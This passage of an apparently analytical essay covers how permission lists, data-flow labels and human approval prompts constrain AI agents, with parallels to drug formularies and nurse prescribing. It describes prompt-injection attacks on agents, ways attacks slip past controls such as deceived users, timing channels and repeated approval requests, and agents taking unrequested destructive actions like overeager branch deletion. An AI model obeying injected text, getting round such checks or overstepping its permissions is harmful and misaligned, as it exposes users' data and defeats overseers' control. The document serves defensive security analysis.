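The Rule of Two applies to a whole session. Data-flow tracking applies a similar idea to each piece of data, so one untrusted email need not restrict everything the agent does afterwards. The Chinese Wall leads naturally to this approach, since *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) describes the wall's purpose as preventing certain flows of information.

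The software first labels data where it enters the system. A label might record the data's sources and who may read it. When a tool combines several inputs, its output gets a label based on all of them:

sources(*output*) = ⋃ sources(*input*)

readers(*output*) = ⋂ readers(*input*)

Suppose the assistant summarizes a supplier's email that everyone in purchasing may read and a price sheet that only managers may read. The summary draws on both, so only purchasing managers may read it. Before the assistant sends it, the software checks that the recipient is one of them. It also checks where the recipient's address came from, accepting an address from the employee's request but rejecting one from the supplier's email.

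This becomes difficult when a language model handles the data. A model that has read ten documents could have used any of them in its next tool call, so a cautious system has to attach all ten labels to that call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) explains that untrusted or confidential data then taints the whole conversation and restricts which tools the agent can use later. Its system, FIDES, hides such data in a labeled variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading its contents.

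*Sightline* (2026) tries to remove unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs influenced a call. In its test on AgentDojo, a policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels stopped all 34 attack calls. Several other methods of estimating influence let through an average of up to one attack call. But an estimate can be wrong, and removing a needed label would let data out.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids much of the problem by using two models, an arrangement that Willison had proposed earlier. For the supplier task, it would work roughly like this:

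1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but none of the mail. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest message, extracts the reason for the delay and sends it to the colleague.
2. An interpreter runs the program and labels the supplier's message.
3. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the message and returns the reason. The interpreter carries the labels over to the answer.
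4. Before sending the answer, the interpreter checks its labels against the company's policy.

If the supplier's message contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the second model has no tool for doing so, and the program has no step that forwards mail. The attacker can still influence the text the colleague receives, for example by giving a false reason for the delay.

### Security, unfinished tasks and delay

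Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared CaMeL with their own newer system. ToolFence writes a detailed permission for each expected action. For a payment, the permission specifies the tool, where the recipient and amount must come from, the stage of the task at which the agent may pay, and how many times it may do so. If the agent needs an action that the original plan left out, a separate model reviews the request. These are the results with Qwen3-max as the agent:

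| | No defense | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| Average time, 200 AgentDojo cases | 6.3 seconds | 81.7 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Successful attacks, AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the agent finished about a third fewer tasks. It also took 13 times as long, because CaMeL had to keep generating code. ToolFence's developers ran this comparison, and CaMeL's developers might have configured CaMeL better, but a gap this large probably isn't due to settings alone.

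AgentDojo provides little evidence of how much the labels add. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with another data-flow system on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and both resisted all 105 attacks even with their policies switched off. Separating the model that plans from the model that reads was evidently enough to stop those attacks. AgentLAB is a harder test, in which attackers spread their instructions over several records so that the harmful action looks like a normal step in the task. More than a quarter of those attacks succeeded against ToolFence.

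Li, Cao and Xiao also measured what each part of a permission contributes. They collected 285 unauthorized calls from two benchmarks and added the conditions one at a time:

| What the software checks | Unauthorized calls it lets through |
|---|---|
| Tool only | 89% |
| Tool and source of the arguments | 81% |
| Tool, source and stage of the task | 41% |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 2% |

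None of the legitimate calls failed these checks. The two conditions that depend on history made by far the largest difference, partly because the researchers had deliberately included repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage in the test. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, turning off the argument checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. An agent needs both history and argument checks, and the test's mix of attacks determines which appears more important.

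### What the labels don't cover

A tracker can follow data only inside its own system. If an employee copies a labeled summary into an ordinary spreadsheet and the assistant opens the spreadsheet a week later, the label is gone unless the company has also labeled the spreadsheet. Tiffany and colleagues add that their system doesn't control the timing or order of permitted calls, which a compromised agent can use to communicate.

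Information can also leak when a program skips a step because of a secret, a gap in CaMeL's tracking that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes. A monitor that observes only the steps that run has nothing to label, but somebody who sees the result may be able to work out why the program skipped the step. Leaking one yes-or-no fact per run is usually tolerable, but an agent that runs thousands of times could reveal more. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the related point that CaMeL's programs use a form of Python with features that make strong guarantees about data flow difficult.

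Labels also miss harms that nobody thought to describe. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines breaches that depend on organizational facts the agent can't see, such as a contact's move to a competitor last week. Putting the company's rules in the prompt doesn't help if the agent lacks a fact that a rule depends on. The paper recommends a separate layer of software with access to those facts. That layer works only if somebody records the contact's departure before the agent sends the next message.

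Data-flow tracking is least effective against damage that involves only trusted data. Tiffany and colleagues point out that these systems automatically approve actions with no untrusted input. In Claude Code's overeager branch cleanup, for example, the request came from the user and the branches belonged to the project, so all the data would have been labeled as trusted.

Attackers can exploit this trust too. All five unauthorized calls that passed ToolFence's full check came from one task, in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account number as a "new landlord's". The permission required the number to come from a trusted source, and the user counted as one. Li, Cao and Xiao accept that checking a value's source can't reveal that someone deceived the user who supplied it.

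### Who writes the rules?

A list of tool names is quick to write, but rules about sequences, data sources and permitted readers take far more work. Writing them carelessly can undo most of their benefit, as Jiang and colleagues found with naive descriptions of tools. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agents' permissions and identified limits on the combined effect of many actions as one of the two main remaining gaps.

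An agent's rules also have to change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if the user changes the task halfway through, the agent needs new rules when its context may contain an attacker's text. Clearing the context is safe but loses the work done so far.

Like Progent's developers, Tiffany and colleagues had a language model write the rules. Before the agent starts, the model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, but no mail or web pages, so an attacker can't reach it. For "Pay my Acme invoice", it would require the agent to read the invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay only an amount that appears in an invoice. If the request is to carry out a to-do list, the model leaves a gap in the policy and fills it in once the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list can then influence the rules, but the user chose to delegate to the list.

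The security test was much harsher than an ordinary benchmark run. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with an allowlist that a model had also written for each task.

| | Allowlist for each task | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, AgentDojo, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
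| Attacks ruled out, Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time per task, Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 577 seconds | 679 seconds |

Toolathlon's tasks are longer, and its attacks misuse tools the task needs, which is where an allowlist is weakest. Sapien doubled the share of attacks ruled out but left more than a third possible. Most of those depended on content, such as a false statement in a report the user had asked the agent to write. Software can check who receives the report and which files the agent read beforehand, but not whether the report is true.

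The stricter rules only slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. A rule about combinations can also be both safer and more permissive than an allowlist. On Toolathlon, agents with Sapien finished more tasks than agents with an allowlist, because the model that wrote the allowlist often left out a risky tool. In one AgentDojo task, a to-do list included a reply to an email. The allowlist didn't permit sending email, so the task failed, while Sapien's policy permitted a reply only to the sender.

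The model that writes the policy also makes mistakes, because it hasn't seen the data the agent will find. For example, a rule might require a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, when the database lists the hotel as "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, 11 of the 20 tasks in which Sapien refused a call ended in failure. Sapien reports a refusal to the agent and not to the user, so the user gets no chance to explain that the two names mean the same hotel and overrule it.

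## How do exceptions weaken a list?

An exception is permission to take an unlisted action or to proceed despite a warning. For example, a person would have granted one by overruling Sapien's refusal of the hotel booking, if Sapien had allowed that. Every workable list has exceptions because its author has to write it before knowing every case. The alternative is to list everything anybody might one day need, and a list that long restricts very little.

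The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, kept its drug formulary short by allowing exceptions. According to GAO's *VA Drug Formulary* (2010), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, the VA considered 61 drugs in 2008 and 2009. It added 11 and left off 50 because they offered no significant benefit over listed drugs, few veterans would need them, or each use needed advance review. Physicians could still request any of the 50 for a particular patient. In 2009, 94% of the drugs the VA dispensed were on the formulary. The VA also had a "no buy" category for drugs too dangerous to allow at all, but it was empty in April 2010.

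Some exceptions permit far more than others. A one-time approval permits a single action, such as giving one patient an unlisted drug or running one command, and leaves the list unchanged. A standing approval also permits later actions of the same kind. When a user clicks "don't ask again", for example, a new entry is added to the list and stays there until somebody removes it.

An emergency bypass suspends the usual check. The VA inspector general's *Ineffective Oversight of Community Care Providers’ Special-Authorization Drug Prescribing Increased Pharmacy Workload* (2024) describes a limited version. VA pharmacies normally fill veterans' prescriptions, but outside pharmacies may fill those for urgent drugs on a separate list. Claude Code's bypass mode is much broader, because it switches off permission prompts for a whole session and the user can turn it on without an emergency.

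### Requests for drugs off the formulary

GAO found that a VA prescriber who wants a drug that isn't on the formulary usually sends a form to a pharmacist, who approves or refuses the request. The prescriber can appeal a refusal to the chief of pharmacy at some hospitals, and to the chief of staff or the whole formulary committee at others. According to VA OIG, the pharmacist can approve the drug if the patient has had a documented bad reaction to a listed drug, a listed drug has not worked well enough, or the formulary has no alternative.

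VA OIG examined how this worked for outside physicians whom the VA pays to treat veterans. Between May 2022 and April 2023, VA pharmacists processed about 97,200 of these physicians' prescriptions for drugs that were off the formulary or were on it but needed a justification. From a sample of 117, the auditors estimated that more than 99% had arrived without the required justification. The prescriber eventually supplied one for 22%, and a VA pharmacist found a reason in the patient's records for another 38%. Pharmacists processed the remaining 40% with no documented reason.

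So in most of the cases that had a reason, the person who was supposed to judge the argument also had to come up with it. That makes the check less independent, although a pharmacist who has read the patient's record may know more than one who has read only a form. A missing justification also doesn't prove that the patient didn't need the drug, because the auditors were looking for documents.

Pharmacists also had a good reason not to insist on the paperwork. About 40% of the prescriptions took longer than the VA's four-day standard, and those veterans waited about 11 days on average. The outside physicians' software couldn't flag drugs that needed a justification or let physicians attach one, and only about 2% of the physicians had completed the relevant training. VA managers had little idea of the delay. Their dashboard showed about 5% of requests as late, partly because many pharmacies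 started counting only when the justification arrived.

Exceptions within a single hospital can stray just as far from the policy. Pummer, Shalaby and Erush (2009), in *Ordering Off the Menu*, followed 237 orders that prescribers at a university hospital entered as non-formulary over six weeks. In 72 cases the drug was actually on the formulary, and in another 71 the order was for medicine the patient already had. Of the remaining 94, only 39% met the hospital's criteria for an exception. The 237 orders also had a high prescribing error rate (28%). About half of the errors were wrong doses and a third were misspellings, which suggests that prescribers were typing details that the ordering system would have supplied for a listed drug. An exception can therefore remove safeguards unrelated to whether the drug should be on the list.

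Some exceptions get much closer attention. At Maccabi, an Israeli health insurer, a committee of six physicians, three pharmacists, a social worker, a lawyer and a budget adviser votes on each exemption request. In *Factors affecting decisions of an HMO Drug Exemptions Committee*, Topol, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied 335 requests for non-cancer drugs, of which the committee approved 84.2%. It was more likely to approve a drug with strong evidence or for a rare disease, and less likely to approve an expensive drug or one with a good alternative.

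The researchers followed the patients for a median of 33 months. The patient clearly benefited after 76% of the approvals, but only 47% of the refusals looked right in hindsight. In the other refusals, the patient got worse without the drug or bought it with private insurance and improved. Some of those who got worse might also have gotten worse on the drug, so the true share of mistaken refusals is probably smaller. But 46 of the 53 refused requests had moderate or strong evidence behind them, and 45 exceeded the insurer's cost limit. The committee mostly turned down expensive drugs, so its refusals are weak evidence of how well such a committee would stop dangerous ones.

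Approval rates are lower in some settings. In *Association of Supporting Trial Evidence and Reimbursement for Off-Label Use*, insurers accepted 64% of 695 requests to pay for cancer drugs outside their approved uses and rejected 27%, with no recorded decision for the rest. In *Factors Associated With Off-Label Oncology Prescriptions*, Gordon, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) graded the evidence behind 708 such uses that an Israeli hospital committee had approved. The evidence was sufficient for 48%, limited for 45% and inadequate for 7%. The committee wasn't necessarily lax, because an earlier treatment had failed in more than half of these cases, and a patient with no good options may reasonably accept weaker evidence.

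### Why a high override rate is not an error rate

A prescriber who overrides a drug interaction alert also makes an exception, usually without needing anyone else's agreement. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of alerts about interactions, allergies, doses and other problems. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

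Both can be good reasons. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians therefore compared a sample of overrides with the patients' records and published guidelines. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. If clinicians override a share *o* of alerts, and a share *q* of those overrides is appropriate, the share of alerts that they wrongly override is:

*w* = *o* × (1 − *q*)

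The next table applies this to three kinds of alert. The interaction alerts come from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices, and the kidney alerts from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. The formulary alerts, which warn that a drug is not on the list, come from a study that Poly and colleagues reviewed.

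| Alert | Overridden (*o*) | Appropriate overrides (*q*) | Wrongly overridden (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug is off the formulary | 61% | 83% | 11% |
| Two drugs interact | 60% | 68% | 19% |
| Drug is risky with poor kidney function | 78% | 29% | 55% |

Clinicians overrode the formulary and interaction alerts at almost the same rate but made nearly twice as many mistakes with the interaction alerts. Mistakes were far more common with the kidney alerts than their override rate alone would suggest. These error rates are rough, since the interaction study sampled overrides only from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, who may not be typical.

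An override can even mean that the alert worked. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that physicians overrode interaction alerts at a high rate and that pharmacists seldom recommended a change. Yet 88.4% of survey respondents rated the system as moderately to very useful. This is partly because a physician may override the alert and then stop the other drug or order a heart tracing, in which case the software records an override even though the physician acted on the warning.

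Still, some overrides harm patients. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for drug injuries after inappropriate overrides, and all five found an increase. Frequent alerts may also make prescribers less attentive. In the kidney study, prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70%. Alert fatigue may explain the difference, but the prescribers who received more alerts may also have had sicker patients with fewer alternatives.

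Poor records make it harder to tell good overrides from bad ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff overrode 95% and recorded no reason for 37.7%. For inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts per 100 drugs ordered, so a physician would have had to answer about three per drug.

### What people approve when an agent asks

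Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, asked users to approve 15.8% of its tool calls during one week, and that users approved 97.1% of those requests.

These approval rates also don't measure how often users make mistakes, because most prompts concern harmless commands and even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. Measuring how often people approve harmful actions requires a test that includes harmful actions.

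Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they stopped only about 5%. The automatic reviewer in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

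Chance is a minor concern with this many testers, since the 95% confidence interval is roughly 12–16%. It is less clear whether the result applies to ordinary users. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a customer database. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default, which gave it an interest in showing that human review works badly.

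The fall over a session is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare testers who saw it early with others who saw it late. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. But fatigue is a plausible explanation, and even the 17% caught at the beginning is very low. A much more careful group could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still approve about half of them.

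Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving anything in the finished code for a reviewer to notice.

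Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Developers who gave their agents more independence tended to look less closely when an agent did ask for approval.

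The developers described their own habits, and Wu and colleagues didn't try to recruit a representative sample. They also discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. The survey is a reason to doubt that more warnings would make people careful, though it can't show that knowing about incidents makes anyone careless.

### How much of the boundary is left

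Many users also avoid the prompts. Giri and Raina report that 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with all approvals switched off, and Anthropic puts the figure for Claude Code at 25% of interactive sessions. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point used bypass mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and those standing approvals accumulate.

A rough calculation shows what this does to a list. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action that is not on its list, and the software refers unlisted actions to the user. If *b* is the share of sessions in bypass mode and *c* is the share of dangerous actions that users catch when asked, the share that goes ahead is:

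*b* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)

With Anthropic's figures of *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.136, about 90% of these actions would go ahead, even though the list would have correctly identified every one as unlisted. The calculation combines figures from different groups of people, and it assumes that dangerous actions are equally common in both kinds of session and that no sandbox or automatic reviewer intervenes. It still shows why a list that refers unlisted actions to a person is much weaker than one that refuses them.

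By the same formula, if nobody used bypass mode but users remained as inattentive as the testers, 86% of the dangerous actions would still go ahead. If users caught 90% of dangerous actions when prompted but a quarter of sessions still ran in bypass mode, about 33% would go ahead, most of them in the bypassed sessions. Better prompts would therefore help much more if people left them switched on.

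### Fewer prompts

The obvious remedy for tired users is to ask them less often. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that had removed unimportant drug interaction alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of those that remained. That rate is high for such alerts, though the practices may also have differed from others in their patients and software.

Past exceptions can show which approval prompts to remove. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, staff approved 223,266 orders for off-formulary drugs between 2009 and 2012, about 1.5% of all new drug orders. *Review of Nonformulary Medication Approvals in an Academic Medical Center* (2017) found that just two drugs in each leading class accounted for most of the approvals. A committee could make better use of its time by examining those drugs properly and deciding whether to list them than by considering the same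 request thousands of times. A company could do the same with the commands its users approve most often, provided it lists a narrow version of each.

Kiro reduced its prompts by having a language model review actions that the user's rules don't cover. In a week of internal use, about 30% of actions went to this review, which referred about 2% of them to the user. The review therefore prompted the user about once every 170 actions, in addition to any prompts the user's own rules required. Before, Kiro had asked about nearly one action in six. Giri and Raina don't report how many of the model's decisions were right, so their figures don't show whether the agent was safer.

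Showing people fewer prompts also isn't enough to make them catch dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen many prompts.

### Approving a plan

A user can approve a plan for the whole task instead of each step. For example, an office assistant might propose to find the supplier's email, extract the new delivery date and send it to one named colleague. The user can then see how the steps fit together, whereas a prompt with only the words "Send this message?" leaves out the reason for sending it and what the agent has read.

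People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of the requests. However, a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task and 54% when it chose a bad approach, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Nobody has repeated the tester study with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, so it is unclear whether users would catch more dangerous steps that way.

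The plan also has to limit what the agent can do. If the software treats it only as a description of the agent's intentions, the agent can depart from it after the user approves it. Sapien and CaMeL enforce something closer to a binding plan, but the user doesn't normally review their rules. A company could combine the two approaches by showing the user a short plan and blocking any call outside it. Any step not in the plan would then require a new decision, and an overly vague plan ("handle the supplier's email") would bring back the original problem.

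### Approvals that expire

Expiry dates limit how long a bad exception can last. *An institutional audit of the use of novel drugs in pediatric oncology* describes a hospital committee that accepted 18 applications to give children cancer drugs outside their approved uses. In 14 cases it approved the drug for a set period, from a single dose to 12 months. Clinicians later requested six extensions for three patients, and one of these patients received four extensions.

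That record shows clinicians can work with time limits on exceptions, but the audit didn't test whether the limits prevented harm. The committee never recorded the precise medical reason for the drug in its minutes. Without it, whoever considers an extension can't easily check whether the original reason still applies, and renewal may become a formality.

An agent's permission to contact a particular server could expire when the task ends. Very short limits would bring back the constant prompts, so the length should depend on how much harm the permission could do. An expiry is most important for a bypass. If the bypass ended after an hour, or applied only to a separate list of urgent actions as the VA's does, users would be less likely to use an emergency measure for routine work.

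### Approving the exact effect

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong action if the agent writes the description of it. Suppose the agent asks to send a report to the user's manager but doesn't mention a second recipient. The user would approve the request without knowing that someone else will also receive the report.

European payment rules address a similar problem. When a customer approves a remote payment, the approval code must be tied to the amount and the recipient that the customer sees, and a change to either one makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this idea to agents. Their system works as follows:

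1. The agent requests an action, and a separate program that the agent can't reach records the full details.
2. This program displays the details to the user. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user approves on a phone, which signs a fingerprint of the recorded action. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any detail changes.
4. The program carries out the recorded action once, if the approval hasn't expired.

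If *h* is the fingerprint the user signed and *H*(*a*) is the fingerprint of action *a*, then:

*a* runs only if *H*(*a*) = *h*

An approval for one email therefore can't be used for a different email, or for the same email twice. The researchers proved this under three stated assumptions, using a program that checks security protocols. The system also held up in 27,108 scripted trials.

In a simulation, displaying the true details made attacks that relied on a false description much less likely to succeed. The approver compared what the screen showed with the user's task, and these attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the text and 3% when the separate program did. Fifteen language models were also tested as approvers. They caught 30% of attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the true details. They wrongly refused 16% of harmless requests designed to look suspicious,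 mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

No people took part in these experiments. A language model reads every line of every request, but people may not, and an accurate display can't help users who don't read it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they saw the command itself. The best evidence about people is indirect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Having something specific to check may encourage people to check it, or careful developers may both inspect code changes and review actions closely.

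Kodathala and colleagues found other limitations. Using a phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own computer. In simulations, an agent that kept sending requests obtained an approval 45–60% of the time, despite limits on how many it could send. The system also never requests approval for an action that the company's rules already allow, so it can't correct an entry that permits too much.

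A company can decide not to let users approve exceptions for the most harmful actions through a prompt. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do this must run the command themselves or leave auto mode. This protects against a careless click, but a user who leaves auto mode for one such command and forgets to switch back has bypassed the restriction for later commands too.

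## How does a list grow and go out of date?

List creep is the gradual widening of a list through small additions. For example, a user may click "don't ask again" during one busy afternoon, and that permission may still be in force a year later. A list can also go out of date without anyone editing it, through drift, which happens when an entry keeps its name but what it does changes. If the office assistant's list names its whole mail program, the assistant can use any function that an update adds.

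Both processes change the agent's reach, which now depends on the date *t*:

*A*ₜ = ⋃ ⟦*e*⟧ₜ, over all *e* ∈ *L*ₜ

Creep adds entries to *L*ₜ, while drift changes ⟦*e*⟧ₜ. Comparing this month's settings file with last month's shows every added entry but none of the changed tools, so the two problems need different maintenance.

### Broad permissions in Claude Code

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules that let an interpreter such as Python run anything, which permits nearly as much.

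Anthropic says "that share" was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, but doesn't specify which share. Going by the grammar, it seems to mean the 49.5% who had written any shell rule. If the 5% and 43% are also shares of all active users, as seems likely, it hardly matters which share was growing, because about 97% of the people who wrote a shell rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of the rule-writers only, about 24% of all users had such a broad rule.

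An increase of one percentage point a week is fast. About half of users still have no rule, so it would mean that roughly 2% of those without a rule write their first one each week, assuming hardly anybody deletes one. But the figures measure creep only indirectly, because they count users with at least one rule and treat a user with one rule from January the same as a user with sixty.

The figures also don't show whether broad rules cause harm. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and the model found serious, unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Broad rules might explain part of this gap, since users in manual mode get no prompt for the commands those rules cover, but Anthropic didn't separate any effect of the rules from that of the approval mode.

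Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Colleagues are unlikely to notice them because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), saved approvals go into a personal file, separate from the team's common rules, that stays out of the project's shared history. A reviewer who reads every change to the shared project would not see a teammate's permission to run any Python script.

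The handbook also describes a way to partly limit creep. Claude Code applies prohibitions before permissions, so a rule that forbids a command still blocks it even if a user later adds a narrower rule to allow it. A company can therefore write a few prohibitions that no later approval overrides. These prohibitions are a denylist, though, so they cover only the commands that somebody thought to forbid.

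Shared configuration files seem to have the opposite problem, which is that people rarely change them after writing them. Madatha found that 58% of the 6,145 agent configuration files in the GitHub study had only one saved version, and 74% had no more than two. The files had a median age of four months, so many had had little time to need a revision. Very few of them declared permissions, so this is evidence about how people maintain agents' instructions in general, and only weak evidence about allowlists.

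### Permissions that nobody uses

Companies had this problem with human employees before they had agents. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that workers used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days. The study covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, which works out to about 1,500 permissions per worker, with 60 of them used. Almost a third of workers could change or delete sensitive data. Most people never try the other 1,440 permissions, but an agent using an employee's login can use all of them, and may try one when its first approach fails.

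The figures for cloud accounts are similar but less clear. Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* gives 92% for cloud permissions in general, whereas NHI Mgmt Group's *Unused cloud permissions are widening enterprise blast radius* gives the same figure for sensitive permissions only. The narrower claim is safer to rely on. An older report, Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, found that people and programs used 1% of the permissions they held. These figures aren't evidence of improvement, because the companies counted different things. The companies also sell security products, so they have an interest in making the problem look large.

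In Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), 18% of organizations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that Amazon's AI services could take on immediately.

Permissions can go unused for reasons other than creep. Sonrai Security explains that companies grant broad access at the start, when nobody knows what a program will need, and copy roles from templates that were already too generous. Those lists are too long from the first day, whereas creep leaves access in place after the project it was for has ended. An unused permission may also be needed later, since 90 days of records can easily miss the annual accounts or a backup that an engineer restores once a year.

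### Britain's list for nurse prescribers

For a decade, Britain expanded a list of drugs that nurses could prescribe, then largely abandoned it. The Scottish Government's *An Evaluation of the Expansion of Nurse Prescribing in Scotland* traces the idea to a 1986 report, which proposed letting nurses prescribe from a "limited list of items and simple agents". Parliament passed the necessary act in 1992, and the detailed rules followed in 1994. After a pilot, district nurses and health visitors, who mostly treat people at home and in the community, began prescribing nationwide in 1996.

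| From | What qualified nurses could prescribe |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Items on a short formulary, for district nurses and health visitors only |
| 2002 | Medicines sold without a prescription, plus almost 180 prescription-only medicines |
| 2005 | The same, with 240 prescription-only medicines |
| 2006 | Any licensed medicine within the nurse's competence, with limits on controlled drugs |

The 2002 list, called the Nurse Prescribers' Extended Formulary, was open to any registered nurse or midwife who took the extra training. According to the official guide *Extending independent nurse prescribing*, nurses could prescribe the listed prescription-only medicines only for listed medical conditions. They also couldn't prescribe a drug for a use outside its license, except for certain medicines in palliative care.

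Use of the list grew much faster than the list itself. Scotland had six nurse prescribers in 1996 and more than 3,200 by March 2006. The number of items they prescribed rose from 1,871 in the first year to 447,787 in the last. Dressings still made up 43% of the total in 2006, but nurses had also moved into areas where a mistake could be more serious. They prescribed four items for the heart and circulation in 2001 and 3,628 in 2006.

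In October 2005, the national Committee on Safety of Medicines recommended that suitably trained nurses and pharmacists be allowed to prescribe any licensed medicine for any condition within their competence. The change took effect on May 1, 2006, according to *Standards of proficiency for nurse and midwife prescribers* from the NMC, the nursing regulator. Nurses who had qualified to use the extended formulary became "nurse independent prescribers". The short original list remained in use for community nurses who take only the training for it.

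### Erosion or learning?

Judged by its length alone, the list looks like a safeguard wearing away. It grew at each step until the government abandoned it, and the people it restricted wanted it to grow. Latter, Maben and colleagues (2005), in *An Evaluation of Extended Formulary Independent Nurse Prescribing*, surveyed 246 nurses in England, and the vast majority considered the list's limits unhelpful. About a fifth prescribed fewer than five items a week, most often because of those limits.

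The limits didn't always stop a nurse's decision from taking effect, because many nurses who couldn't prescribe a drug themselves asked a doctor to sign the prescription. The list added a second opinion only if the doctor examined the case properly, and otherwise just delayed the prescription.

Latter and colleagues also examined the quality of the nurses' work at ten sites. Researchers observed consultations and sent a sample to a panel of medical experts. The panel judged that the nurses generally chose suitable drugs and doses, but it had a few concerns about how they took histories and reached diagnoses. Observers noticed that nurses asked less often about allergies and over-the-counter medicines. These gaps matter more as the list grows, because a nurse who can prescribe more drugs has more dangerous combinations to avoid.

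The evaluation, published before the committee's recommendation, was good evidence for extending the list a little but weaker evidence for replacing it. The nurses had prescribed safely from at most 240 prescription-only medicines, and nobody had observed them prescribing from thousands. Antibiotics, for example, were the addition nurses most wanted, and most nurses said they would be happy to prescribe a greater range, but 18% disagreed that they were aware of the issues around antibiotic resistance.

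Evidence from after 2006 mostly supports the decision. The University of Southampton's *Strong support for nurse and pharmacist prescribing* (2011) reports that the first national evaluation under the new rules found prescribing safe and appropriate. Latter led that study too, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. But Stirling, in the doctors' magazine *Pulse*, reported that the same evaluation found prescribing was not always cost-effective or in line with guidelines, and that a quarter of respondents raised possible limits in nurses' and pharmacists' ability to assess and diagnose patients.

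A later Cochrane review covered 46 studies from several countries in which nurses, pharmacists or other non-doctors prescribed. Their patients did about as well as doctors' patients on blood pressure, diabetes control and cholesterol. The evidence on harmful side effects was of low certainty, and *Collaborative Primary-Care Workforce Models* points out that some of the studies didn't report side effects at all. The planned review *Prevalence and types of prescribing errors made by non-medical prescribers* aims to establish how often such prescribers make errors.

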